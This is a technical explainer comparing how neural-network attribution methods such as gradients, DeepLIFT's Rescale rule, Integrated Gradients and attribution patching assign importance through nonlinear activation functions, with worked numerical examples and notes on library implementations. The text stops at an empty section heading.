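# How attribution methods pass importance through nonlinear activation functions: gradient, reference slope and path average

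## Why an activation function forces a choice

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the input features. Each feature's share, called its attribution, is a number that measures how much the feature contributed. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the attributions form a map of which pixels counted for or against a label. In a language model, the features are tokens, the words and word fragments of the prompt. The same calculation can score units inside a network, and many researchers now use it to search a language model for the parts that produce a particular behaviour. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also mention more everyday uses, such as debugging a model or showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

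Most fast attribution methods start from the output and pass importance back towards the inputs, one operation at a time. At each operation, they multiply the importance by a number called the multiplier. Where a layer only adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier is usually the weight. At the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, researchers use at least six different multipliers, and the attributions depend on which one they pick.

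### Weights, activation functions and paths

A typical layer does two things. Each unit j first adds up its inputs, multiplying each by a learned weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

Neuron j then applies an activation function f to zⱼ and passes f(zⱼ) to the next layer. ReLU, one of the simplest, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at both ends. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, are smooth functions similar to ReLU. Without f, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one linear function.

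Training a network already involves a backward pass, backpropagation, which computes derivatives by the chain rule of calculus. A step back from unit j to its input i multiplies by wⱼᵢ · f′(zⱼ). An input usually reaches the output by many routes, and the full derivative is a sum over all of them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it in this form:

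∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths from xᵢ to S of (product of the weights on the path × product of the f′(z) on the path)

Here S is the output. The weights are the same for every input, but the derivatives f′(z) vary with the input because each depends on the value of z at its unit.

### With a linear model there is nothing to choose

Without activation functions, the output is S = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + b, where aᵢ is the sum, over all paths from feature i to the output, of the product of the weights along each path. If each feature i changes by Δxᵢ, the output changes by Σᵢ aᵢΔxᵢ, and feature i's share of that change is aᵢΔxᵢ. No feature's effect depends on any other feature, so no part of the change is left to divide among them.

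Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments whose total value after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first and 10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by weight alone reverses the order, since a dollar in the second returns almost ten times as much. Both rankings are correct, because the weight shows where the next dollar would earn most and the product of weight and amount invested shows how much of the total came from each investment. Some disagreements about multipliers, discussed later, are about which of these two things an attribution should measure.

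For a linear model with a starting point of zero, five well-known attribution methods provably all return aᵢxᵢ. They agree because the activation function f is just f(z) = z. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, the slope between any two of its points is 1, and the ratio of its output to its input is 1, so every candidate multiplier is the same. When f is nonlinear, these multipliers can differ, and an attribution method has to choose one.

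### The reference, and completeness

A change is measured between two inputs, the actual input and a reference input. The reference, also called the baseline, stands for the absence of whatever the attribution is supposed to explain. Hidden units have reference values too. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced DeepLIFT in its present form, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) obtain these values by running the network on the reference input and recording every activation. If a unit's summed input is z at the actual input and z₀ at the reference input, then Δz = z − z₀.

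The choice of reference depends on the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-zero image for handwritten digits on a plain background, and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. In language models, the reference is often a second prompt that differs from the first in one detail. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list further options, including the population mean and a blurred copy of an image, and argue that every attribution method depends on such choices. Even a method without an explicit reference may have an implicit one. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value, treats that value as a change from zero.

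With a reference in place, one can require that the attributions account for the whole change in the output:

Σᵢ attributionᵢ = S(x) − S(x₀)

where x₀ is the reference input. This is completeness; Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a sanity check on the accounting, and consider it most clearly desirable when the output is itself a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and not just a way to pick the top label. Completeness is a weaker demand than it may look. If only one feature differs from the reference, it fixes that feature's attribution exactly. If a thousand features differ, it fixes the total and leaves the division open.

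### Checking an attribution by experiment

Another way to find out what a feature does is to change it and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered different portions of a picture with a grey square and watched the classifier's output, a method called occlusion. Ancona and colleagues use a version that sets one feature at a time to zero and records S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0). This involves no backward pass or multiplier, so the result is a fact about the network's behaviour. But each feature needs its own run, and such experiments can take hours for a single image. The patch size also affects the result. In one of their examples, the map concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large.

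Activation patching does the same thing inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter:

1. runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values;
2. runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one chosen component's value with the saved one;
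3. measures how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every component of interest.

Because the two prompts share their grammar and topic, the result isolates the components that handle the landmark. If a component has the value a in one run and a + δ in the other, and M is the score of interest as a function of that value, the patch changes the score by M(a + δ) − M(a). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this the gold-standard causal test.

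Patching is again limited by the number of runs it needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five language models, each with at most four billion parameters. They have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons, which is much less manageable. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a linear approximation, reduces the number of runs by computing the gradient of M once for all components and multiplying it by each component's δ. A multiplier is good for this purpose if its estimates are close to the effects patching would have found.

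Neither experiment defines a correct attribution. Both usually change one thing and hold everything else fixed, which misleads when either of two parts of a network can produce the same behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a behaviour occurs whenever A or B is active, corrupting only one of them has no effect. Restoring either one in a run where both are corrupted does bring the behaviour back, so the direction of the patch matters. Ancona and colleagues similarly note that when two features interact, one number per feature cannot match both the effect of removing each alone and the effect of removing them together.

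### A chain rule with an open slot

Ancona and colleagues noticed that several methods with quite different published formulas become one calculation if the sum over paths has an open slot where f′(z) used to be. Put any function g(z) in that slot:

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights × product of the g(z))

With g = f′ this is the ordinary derivative. Other choices of g give other methods, and in each case the attribution is the result multiplied by Δxᵢ. The weights stay the same, so these methods differ only in g. In TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, a programmer can replace the derivative of an activation function with a few lines of code and then call ordinary backpropagation.

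DeepLIFT arrives at the same rule from the other end. Shrikumar and colleagues begin with a contribution C, the part of a change Δt in some target unit that belongs to a change Δx in an earlier one, and define the multiplier as m = C/Δx. It resembles a partial derivative, except that the changes are finite. For an input xᵢ that acts on t through hidden units yⱼ, their chain rule for multipliers is

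m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

Ancona and colleagues check that this is their modified rule in different notation. The multiplier is the weight for a linear step and g for an activation function.

In calculus the chain rule is a theorem about infinitesimal changes. Here the changes are finite and the theorem doesn't apply, so the rule needs some other justification, and that turns out to be bookkeeping. Suppose the contributions of the inputs to each hidden unit add up to Δyⱼ, and the contributions of the hidden units to the target add up to Δt. Then

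Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · Δyⱼ = Δt

If the contributions at every unit add up to the change in that unit's output, then the contributions across the network add up to the change in the network's output. In *DeltaTrace*, a method for language models, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this for any computation without loops. One can still chain a g that doesn't meet this condition at each unit, but the total may not match the change in the network's output.

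This choice of slope applies to functions of one variable, such as activation functions. Language models also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and value vectors, and those products need separate rules.

### One unit, three answers

A network with a single ReLU is enough to separate some of the candidates. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

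with a reference of x = 0 and an actual input of x = 2. At the reference, the summed input of the ReLU is z₀ = 1, its output is 1, and y = 0. At the actual input, z = −1, the ReLU gives 0, and y = 1. The true change is 1, and since x is the only feature, all of it belongs to x. Occlusion agrees: setting x back to 0 lowers y by 1.

Going backwards, the only path has a weight of −1 on each side of the ReLU. The two minus signs cancel, so the modified derivative is g, and since Δx = 2, the attribution of x is 2g. The derivative of the ReLU is 0 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1, while the slope of the line between those two points is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5.

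| Multiplier at the ReLU | Value of g | Attribution of x | True change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative at the reference | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slope between reference and input | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 in the top row is correct. The function rises until x = 1 and is flat after that, which is called saturation, so a small change to x at 2 does not change y. The derivative at the reference has the opposite problem, because it extends the initial rise past x = 1, where the function is flat.

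### The candidates

Six multipliers account for most of the methods in use.

| Multiplier | Formula | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at the input | f′(z) | Gradient × Input; attribution patching, with the gradient from the original prompt |
| Derivative at the reference | f′(z₀) | Attribution patching, with the gradient from the corrupted prompt |
| Reference slope | (f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀) | DeepLIFT's Rescale rule; DeltaTrace |
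| Output-to-input ratio | f(z) / z | Basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation; relevance patching |
| Path average | mean of the network's gradient at x₀ + α(x − x₀), for α from 0 to 1 | Integrated Gradients; edge attribution patching with integrated gradients |
| Separate positive and negative multipliers | Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ | DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule |

Attribution patching appears twice because researchers differ over which run should supply the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the original prompt, whereas Zhang and Wang describe linearising around the corrupted one. When the corrupted prompt is the reference, "attribution patching" can therefore refer to either of the derivatives in the worked example.

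The output-to-input ratio, f(z)/z, comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for passing the output's value back through the layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching applies such rules to language models and treats GELU and SiLU as multiplying the input by a constant. The ratio is undefined at z = 0, where Li and Subramani use f′(0) instead.

In the bottom row, Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ are the sums of the positive and the negative contributions to Δz. Δy⁺ is the change in f from adding the positive part, averaged over the cases with and without the negative part already added. Δy⁻ is the same average with the two parts swapped.

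The path average only loosely fits the role of a per-unit multiplier. Integrated Gradients computes the ordinary gradient of the whole network at many points between the reference and the input, then takes the mean, so it multiplies derivatives along each path through the network before averaging. Averaging f′ separately at every unit and then multiplying the averages can give a different answer in a network with more than one nonlinear layer.

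## The derivative at one point: at the input or at the reference

The simplest multiplier at an activation function is its derivative, f′(z). Training already uses this derivative, so researchers could start explaining a network's outputs with software they already had. Several of the other multipliers were designed to fix the derivative's failures, but some of them lack advantages that the gradient has.

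### What the gradient gets right

The gradient takes little compute. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative of the output with respect to every input feature and hidden unit, whereas occluding the pixels of a 224 × 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the model. The gradient also needs no special rules where a language model multiplies two computed quantities, because the product rule of calculus covers that case.

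The derivative depends only on the function a network computes, because it is the limit of (S(x + h) − S(x))/h as h approaches 0, and the only network quantities in that expression are outputs. Two networks that return the same output for every input therefore have the same gradient wherever it exists, even if one has twice as many layers. Researchers call this property implementation invariance, and some of the other multipliers lack it.

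For small changes the gradient is also exactly right. If h is a small change to the features, then

S(x + h) = S(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + (a remainder that shrinks faster than h)

Anyone can check the bare gradient by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again. It also doesn't require choosing a reference or deciding what the absence of a pixel means. Shrikumar and colleagues count the lack of a reference as a weakness, because the bare gradient describes the network's behaviour only at one input value, not over a range of inputs.

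### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues call the bare gradient a local attribution. It describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the actual input. This is useful for finding ways to change the output, such as an adversarial perturbation, a minimal change to an image that makes a classifier fail. A global attribution describes how much a feature contributed compared with a reference. In their example of the two investments, the returns per dollar are the local attributions, and the amounts the investments brought in are the global attributions.

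Gradient × Input is a global method, and it credits both investments correctly. But its multiplier is still the local derivative, which works here only because the returns are linear. Suppose the second investment paid 10 dollars per dollar on the first 1,000 dollars and nothing beyond that, and someone invested 2,000 dollars. The investment would contribute 10,000 dollars, but Gradient × Input would credit it with 0, because an extra dollar would add nothing and the derivative would be 0.

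### Gradient × Input as a tangent

Researchers originally multiplied by the input to get sharper maps, and as Ancona and colleagues point out, it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. A Taylor expansion gives a better justification. Near the actual input x, the output is close to its tangent:

S(x′) ≈ S(x) + Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x)

Putting the reference x₀ in place of x′ and rearranging gives

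S(x) − S(x₀) ≈ Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x)

If the reference is zero, then Δxᵢ = xᵢ and each term of the sum is Gradient × Input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states this in the first of a series of theorems that rewrite fourteen attribution methods as Taylor expansions. Lee (2022), in a university lecture, interprets each term as an estimate of the effect of setting that feature to zero. On this reading, Gradient × Input approximates occlusion with less computation.

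The tangent can just as well touch the function at the reference. Expanding about x₀ and evaluating at x gives

S(x) − S(x₀) ≈ Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀)

The left-hand side is the same as before. On the right, the backward pass now uses the activations from the reference input, so the multiplier at each activation function is f′(z₀) instead of f′(z). There is no algebraic reason to prefer either point, since both formulas estimate the same change in the output from the slope at one end of it.

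### The error terms

To compare the errors, follow the output along the straight line from the reference to the input. Let φ(α) = S(x₀ + αΔx), so that φ(0) is the output at the reference and φ(1) the output at the input. If φ has a second derivative, Taylor's theorem gives

S(x) − S(x₀) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x) − ½φ″(c)

S(x) − S(x₀) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀) + ½φ″(d)

where c and d are two usually different points between 0 and 1, and

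φ″ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ΔxᵢΔxⱼ · ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Each term of φ″ contains a product of two changes, so halving the distance to the reference cuts the error to roughly a quarter. The two errors have opposite signs if the function curves the same way along the whole line. For example, if S = x², x = 3 and the reference is 0, the true change is 9. The derivative at the input is 6, which gives an estimate of 6 × 3 = 18, or 9 too high. The derivative at the reference is 0, which gives an estimate of 0, or 9 too low.

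The error has two sources, which Deng and colleagues separate. The terms with i = j come from the curvature in a single feature, and the terms with i ≠ j come from interactions between features. Gradient × Input drops both kinds. Occlusion of one feature keeps the curvature in that feature but contains no interaction terms, because every other feature stays where it was:

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ − ½xᵢ² · ∂²S/∂xᵢ² + …

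If the output is linear in each feature separately, Gradient × Input equals occlusion, but the attributions may not sum to the change in output. For S = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, both methods give each feature 6, for a sum of 12, although the output rises only from 0 to 6. Using the derivative at the reference, x₁ = x₂ = 0, gives each feature 0.

A network of ReLUs has kinks where no derivative exists, and Deng and colleagues concede in a footnote that their expansion doesn't strictly apply to it. They suggest reasoning about softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, instead. For a ReLU network it is easy enough to work out the error directly. Suppose that the line from reference to input crosses one kink, after a fraction k of its length, and that the slope of φ changes there from p to q. Then

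- the true change is kp + (1 − k)q;
- the derivative at the reference gives p, which is off by (1 − k)(q − p);
- the derivative at the input gives q, which is off by k(p − q).

Each estimate applies one slope to the whole line, so it is wrong on the other side of the kink. If the line crosses no kink, both estimates are exact, however long the line is.

### Saturation

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the best-known failure with a network of two inputs and one ReLU:

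h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

For inputs of zero or more, y is the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The reference is i₁ = i₂ = 0, where y = 0. The table gives each input's attribution at three points and the results of two experiments.

| i₁ and i₂ | Each input's attribution, derivative at the input | Each input's attribution, derivative at the reference | Drop in y when one input goes to 0 | Drop in y when both go to 0 |
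|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, nothing has saturated and all the figures agree. In the middle row, removing one input lowers the output by 0.4, but the derivative at the actual input is already 0, so it wrongly gives that input no importance. The derivative at the reference gives attributions that are too large. They add up to 1.2, but the output changed by only 1.

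The bottom row, which is the case Shrikumar and colleagues discuss, is less clear-cut. Either input is enough to hold the output at 1, so removing one of them changes nothing, as the derivative of 0 predicts. But the derivative is useless for explaining where the output of 1 came from, because the inputs together produced all of it and the derivative assigns nothing to either. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore criticize occlusion for the same reason, since it can also underestimate a feature whose contribution has saturated.

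Two early variants of the gradient, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, don't help here. Both discard any negative importance that arrives at a ReLU during the backward pass, and guided backpropagation also applies the ordinary derivative. In this network the importance that arrives at h is −1, because y falls as h rises, so both methods assign the inputs zero importance.

### Thresholding

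The opposite failure occurs just after a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, y = ReLU(x − 10), and a reference of x = 0.

| x | Output y | Attribution of x, derivative at the input | Attribution of x, derivative at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, x changes by 0.02 and the output by 0.01, but the attribution jumps from 0 to just over 10. Two almost identical images could therefore receive very different attribution maps. Above the threshold, using the derivative at the input always makes the attribution 10 too large, because it applies a slope of 1 to the ten units over which the function is flat. Using the derivative at the reference avoids the jump only because the attribution is then 0 for every x, including x = 20, where x produces the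 whole output.

The jump in attribution at x = 10 reflects a real change in the output's sensitivity, from 0 to 1, so the gradient is correct as a local attribution on both sides. The attributions also sum to the output if the bias gets its own share. At x = 10.01, the input gets 10.01 and the bias gets −10, for a total of 0.01. But the bias is a constant and has the same value at the reference, so it can't explain a change in the output, and a map of pixel attributions doesn't show its share. With a smooth activation function such as GELU, the attribution rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping, but most of the overshoot remains.

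Both failures occur because the slope is taken at only one point, either the input or the reference, when the activation function bends between them. DeepLIFT's reference slope avoids both failures for a single unit because it is calculated from both points.

### Attribution patching, step by step

For a component inside a language model, the same tangent gives a quick estimate of what activation patching would find. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts that give a city and ask for its country. The clean prompt has Barcelona, and the model should continue with "Spain". The corrupted prompt has Beijing instead. M is again the score of interest, such as how strongly the model favours "Spain". In their version, the experimenter:

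1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the value of every component;
2. runs it on the corrupted prompt and saves those values too;
3. runs one backward pass from M through the clean run, which gives the derivative of M with respect to every component's value;
4. subtracts each component's clean value from its corrupted value and multiplies the difference by the derivative. If the value is a vector, the experimenter does this entry by entry and adds up the results.

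The product estimates how much M would change if the experimenter overwrote that one component in the clean run. If a neuron has the value 0.2 in the clean run and 0.7 in the corrupted one, and the derivative is −3, the estimated effect is 0.5 × −3 = −1.5.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Patching them individually would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. With many pairs, they average the absolute values of the estimates, so that the estimates for a component don't cancel out when it raises the score on one pair and lowers it on another.

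Experimenters rank the components by the size of the estimate, then patch the highest ones to check the estimates. This makes underestimates the more serious error. An estimate that is much too large wastes one run, which reveals the mistake, but a component whose estimate is much too small ends up far down the list, and nobody may ever check it.

### Which run to differentiate

Activation patching works in two directions. The experimenter can copy corrupted values into the clean run, which tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, or clean values into the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Kramár and colleagues call these noising and denoising. Write a for the component's clean value and a* for its corrupted one, and M_clean(v) and M_corr(v) for the score of each run when the component has the value v. The tangent estimates are then

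noising: M_clean(a*) − M_clean(a) ≈ (a* − a) · M′_clean(a)

denoising: M_corr(a) − M_corr(a*) ≈ (a − a*) · M′_corr(a*)

Noising and denoising both use the gradient from the run that the experimenter edits. If the clean prompt is the actual input and the corrupted prompt is the reference, noising uses the derivative at the input and denoising uses the derivative at the reference. Apart from the sign, they correspond to the Taylor expansions around those two points.

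Both derivatives estimate S(x) − S(x₀) when the whole input changes, but they estimate the results of different experiments when a single component changes. The clean gradient estimates the effect of corrupting the component while the rest of the model has clean values, and the corrupted gradient estimates the effect of restoring it while the rest has corrupted values. Suppose i₁ and i₂ in the saturating network are two components of a model, both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting i₁ alone changes nothing, as the clean gradient of 0 predicts. Restoring i₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, as the corrupted gradient of 1 predicts. Both estimates are exact, and they differ because either component alone is enough to produce an output of 1. If the network needed both components, as in y = ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1), the clean gradient would be 1 and the corrupted gradient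 would be 0.

Papers differ on whether to patch the clean run or the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues edit the clean run and differentiate there. They had in mind automated circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a model that produces a behaviour, which usually corrupts more and more of the clean run. They expect denoising, which patches clean values into the corrupted run, to give moderately different results. Li and Subramani also describe patching as copying corrupted values into the clean run, though neither of their two estimators, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and relevance patching, relies on the clean derivative alone. The original version of attribution patching linearised around the corrupted run. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the clean run and Zhang and Wang use the corrupted run, so the clean run is the more common choice in this small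 group of papers.

One objection to using the derivative at the reference is that the reference is often an artificial point, such as an all-zero vector or the average activation, and the response to a small change there may not help explain what the network did with a real input. The objection also applies to Integrated Gradients, because its average includes gradients at and near the reference. A possible reply is that attributions need a fixed total to be meaningful, which is part of the dispute over completeness. That reply may justify an average that includes the reference, but it doesn't justify using the derivative at the reference alone, because the resulting attributions generally don't add up to the change in the output. The objection is much weaker when the reference is a real second prompt, because the derivative there predicts what happens when someone edits that run, and an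 experimenter can make the edit and check.

### When both ends are flat

Taking the gradient in the other run can replace one error with another. If a unit is saturated in the clean run and responsive in the corrupted run, the clean gradient misses its effect and the corrupted gradient tends to exaggerate it. If the unit is responsive in the clean run and below its threshold in the corrupted run, the corrupted gradient misses the effect and the clean gradient tends to exaggerate it. Sometimes both gradients miss the effect. When a sigmoid's summed input goes from −10 to 10, its output changes by almost exactly 1, but its derivative is about 0.000045 at both ends, so either tangent predicts a change of about 0.0009.

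This matters for language models because of attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others. Attention compares a token's query vector with a key vector for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the softmax behaves like a sigmoid. It is therefore nearly flat where an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, so attribution patching can assign almost no importance to a query or key that matters a great deal. They found many such misses, often where patching changed the attention weights considerably.

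To fix this, they replace the tangent at that one step with the actual change in attention weights. They compute the weights that the patched query or key would produce, subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They still linearise the rest of the model at the clean run.

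Kramár and colleagues describe another cause of misses, which can occur without a flat region. A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the tangent overstates the indirect effect by 11 per cent, giving −0.999, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small. To reduce such misses, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. At least one of these results is then free of any cancellation that depends on a single layer.

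The size of the patch also matters, consistent with the error term. Kramár and colleagues expect the gradient to work better for single neurons and attention heads than for whole layers, where a patch changes much more. For layers, they suggest ordinary activation patching, which is practical because a model has far fewer layers than neurons.

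## The slope between reference and input

DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at one point with the reference slope, which it calculates by running the network on both the reference and the input.

### Information where the gradient is zero

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, made the case for this in an earlier version of DeepLIFT. They argue that a ReLU can carry information when it is switched off, for example if it is on at the reference. In their example, two inputs have reference values of 0. A network that fits their numbers is

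h = ReLU(2 + x₁ + 2x₂), S = 0.1 + 0.2h

At the reference, h = 2 and S = 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the ReLU's summed input is −1, so h = 0 and S = 0.1. The change in inputs has lowered the output by 0.4, but the gradient for each input is 0. The paper therefore bases importance on the difference between each unit's activation and its reference activation, which can be large even where the gradient is zero. It also mentions recurrent networks, whose memory units use sigmoid and tanh gates. These gates are almost flat at high and low inputs, even though such inputs can be very significant.

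### Deriving the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT treats the weighted sum and the activation function as separate steps. Subtracting the sum at the reference from the sum at the input gives

Δz = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

The bias cancels, so DeepLIFT never assigns it any importance. As in any linear model, each input gets wᵢΔxᵢ.

The activation function y = f(z) has only one input. Completeness requires the contributions of its inputs to add up to Δy, so the contribution of z must be the whole of Δy. Dividing by Δz gives the multiplier:

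m = Δy/Δz = (f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. In the example above, Δz = −3 and Δh = −2, so m = 2/3. Input x₁ contributes −1 × 1 × 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ −0.13, and x₂, which has twice the weight, contributes about −0.27. Together they account for the drop of 0.4.

Completeness determines this multiplier only if it must hold at every unit. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for the network as a whole without assigning each unit a single slope. The derivation also treats the sum and the activation function as separate steps. If they are treated as one step, h is a function of two inputs, and any division of −2 between them satisfies completeness. The Rescale rule divides it in proportion to wᵢΔxᵢ. This is a further assumption, and it is doubtful when a unit receives both positive and negative contributions, as happens in a network that computes the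 minimum of two numbers.

### From one unit to the whole network

The chain rule for multipliers preserves the total as long as the contributions at each unit add up to the change in that unit's output. The reference slope sⱼ of unit j meets this condition because sⱼΔzⱼ = Δyⱼ. The total is therefore ΔS at the network's output and remains ΔS at each layer back to the features.

If a method replaces the slope with another multiplier gⱼ, unit j adds an error of (gⱼΔzⱼ − Δyⱼ) · M(yⱼ), where M(yⱼ) is the multiplier from yⱼ to the network's output. The attributions' total differs from ΔS by the sum of these errors over all units. The errors can cancel, so the total can be right even when individual units' shares are wrong.

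Each layer must also contain everything the output depends on. If a connection skips a layer, one can insert a unit there that copies the value, with a slope of 1.

### The algorithm

To compute the attributions for one output, the software:

1. runs the network on the reference and stores z₀ and f(z₀) at every activation function;
2. runs it on the actual input and stores z and f(z);
3. divides the differences to get a slope for each unit;
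4. starts with 1 at the output and works backwards, multiplying by the weights at linear steps and by the stored slopes at activation functions, and adding wherever several routes meet;
5. multiplies the number that reaches each feature by Δxᵢ.

The reference slope method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The slopes don't depend on which output the user wants to explain, so explaining a second class takes only one more backward pass.

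### When the input is close to the reference

As z approaches z₀, both differences shrink to 0 and their ratio approaches f′(z₀), by the definition of the derivative. For a sigmoid with z₀ = 0, the slope is about 0.19 at z = 2 and 0.2498 at z = 0.1, and the derivative at 0 is 0.25.

The ratio is 0/0 when Δz is 0, and rounding errors can dominate it when Δz is tiny, so software uses the derivative instead. When Δz is 0, completeness doesn't determine the multiplier m. For example, if one input raises z by 5 and another lowers it by 5, their contributions 5m and −5m add up to 0 for every m. The derivative is the natural choice because it makes the multiplier continuous, at least where f is smooth.

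### Captum's implementation

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, implements the Rescale rule by altering ordinary backpropagation. It joins the input and the reference into one batch, so that a single call runs the network on both. The reference is all zeros unless the user supplies another. Captum attaches small functions called hooks to the activation layers to record their inputs and outputs. During the backward pass, a hook multiplies the importance arriving at its layer by the change in output divided by the change in input. If the change in input is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, the hook uses the ordinary gradient instead. At the end, Captum multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the reference.

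The threshold defaults to 10⁻¹⁰, and users can adjust it to their model's numerical precision. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so two values of that size differ by less than the default only if they are equal. The tangermeme library, which is for DNA models, switches at 10⁻⁶.

Captum applies the rule only to a list of operations that includes ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU but not SiLU. It uses the ordinary derivative for a SiLU layer, so the attributions may no longer add up to the change in output. Captum can return the difference between their sum and that change, which makes completeness a useful test for bugs.

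tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial, shows what such a bug looks like. The model predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA, and one of its outputs goes through a custom nonlinear step. While that step was missing from the list, the attributions missed the change in output by between 0.66 and 1.40 across 20 references. Once the developer had added it, every discrepancy was below 10⁻⁶. The faulty attributions didn't look faulty. For a weakened version of the binding pattern, they still highlighted the pattern, whereas in the corrected ones it disappeared. Captum made the same error without a warning. Its current code also covers many functions and products that programmers write outside a standard layer.

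### The threshold without the jump

For the thresholded unit y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of x = 0, the reference slope is 0 up to x = 10 and (x − 10)/x above it. Multiplying this slope by Δx = x gives the output exactly.

| x | Output y | Reference slope | Attribution of x, Rescale rule | Attribution of x, derivative at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
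| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

The attribution now rises gradually from 0, because the slope changes continuously as x crosses the threshold. The rule also works for the saturating network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). When both inputs are 0.6, the slope is 5/6 and each input gets 0.5, so the attributions sum to 1, the change in y.

Shrikumar and colleagues say that DeepLIFT avoids discontinuities caused by bias terms, but its attributions can still jump without them. One example is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which has no bias, with a reference of zero and x₁ = 5. At x₂ = −5.01 the slope is 0 and both attributions are 0. At x₂ = −4.99 the slope is 1 and the attributions are 5 and −4.99. The jump occurs because z₀ is at the kink of the ReLU, so the reference slope equals the derivative. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference makes z₀ = 0 at every unit, and DeepLIFT gives the same attributions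 as Gradient × Input. Shrikumar and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper that biases in real networks are often not zero.

### What the reference changes

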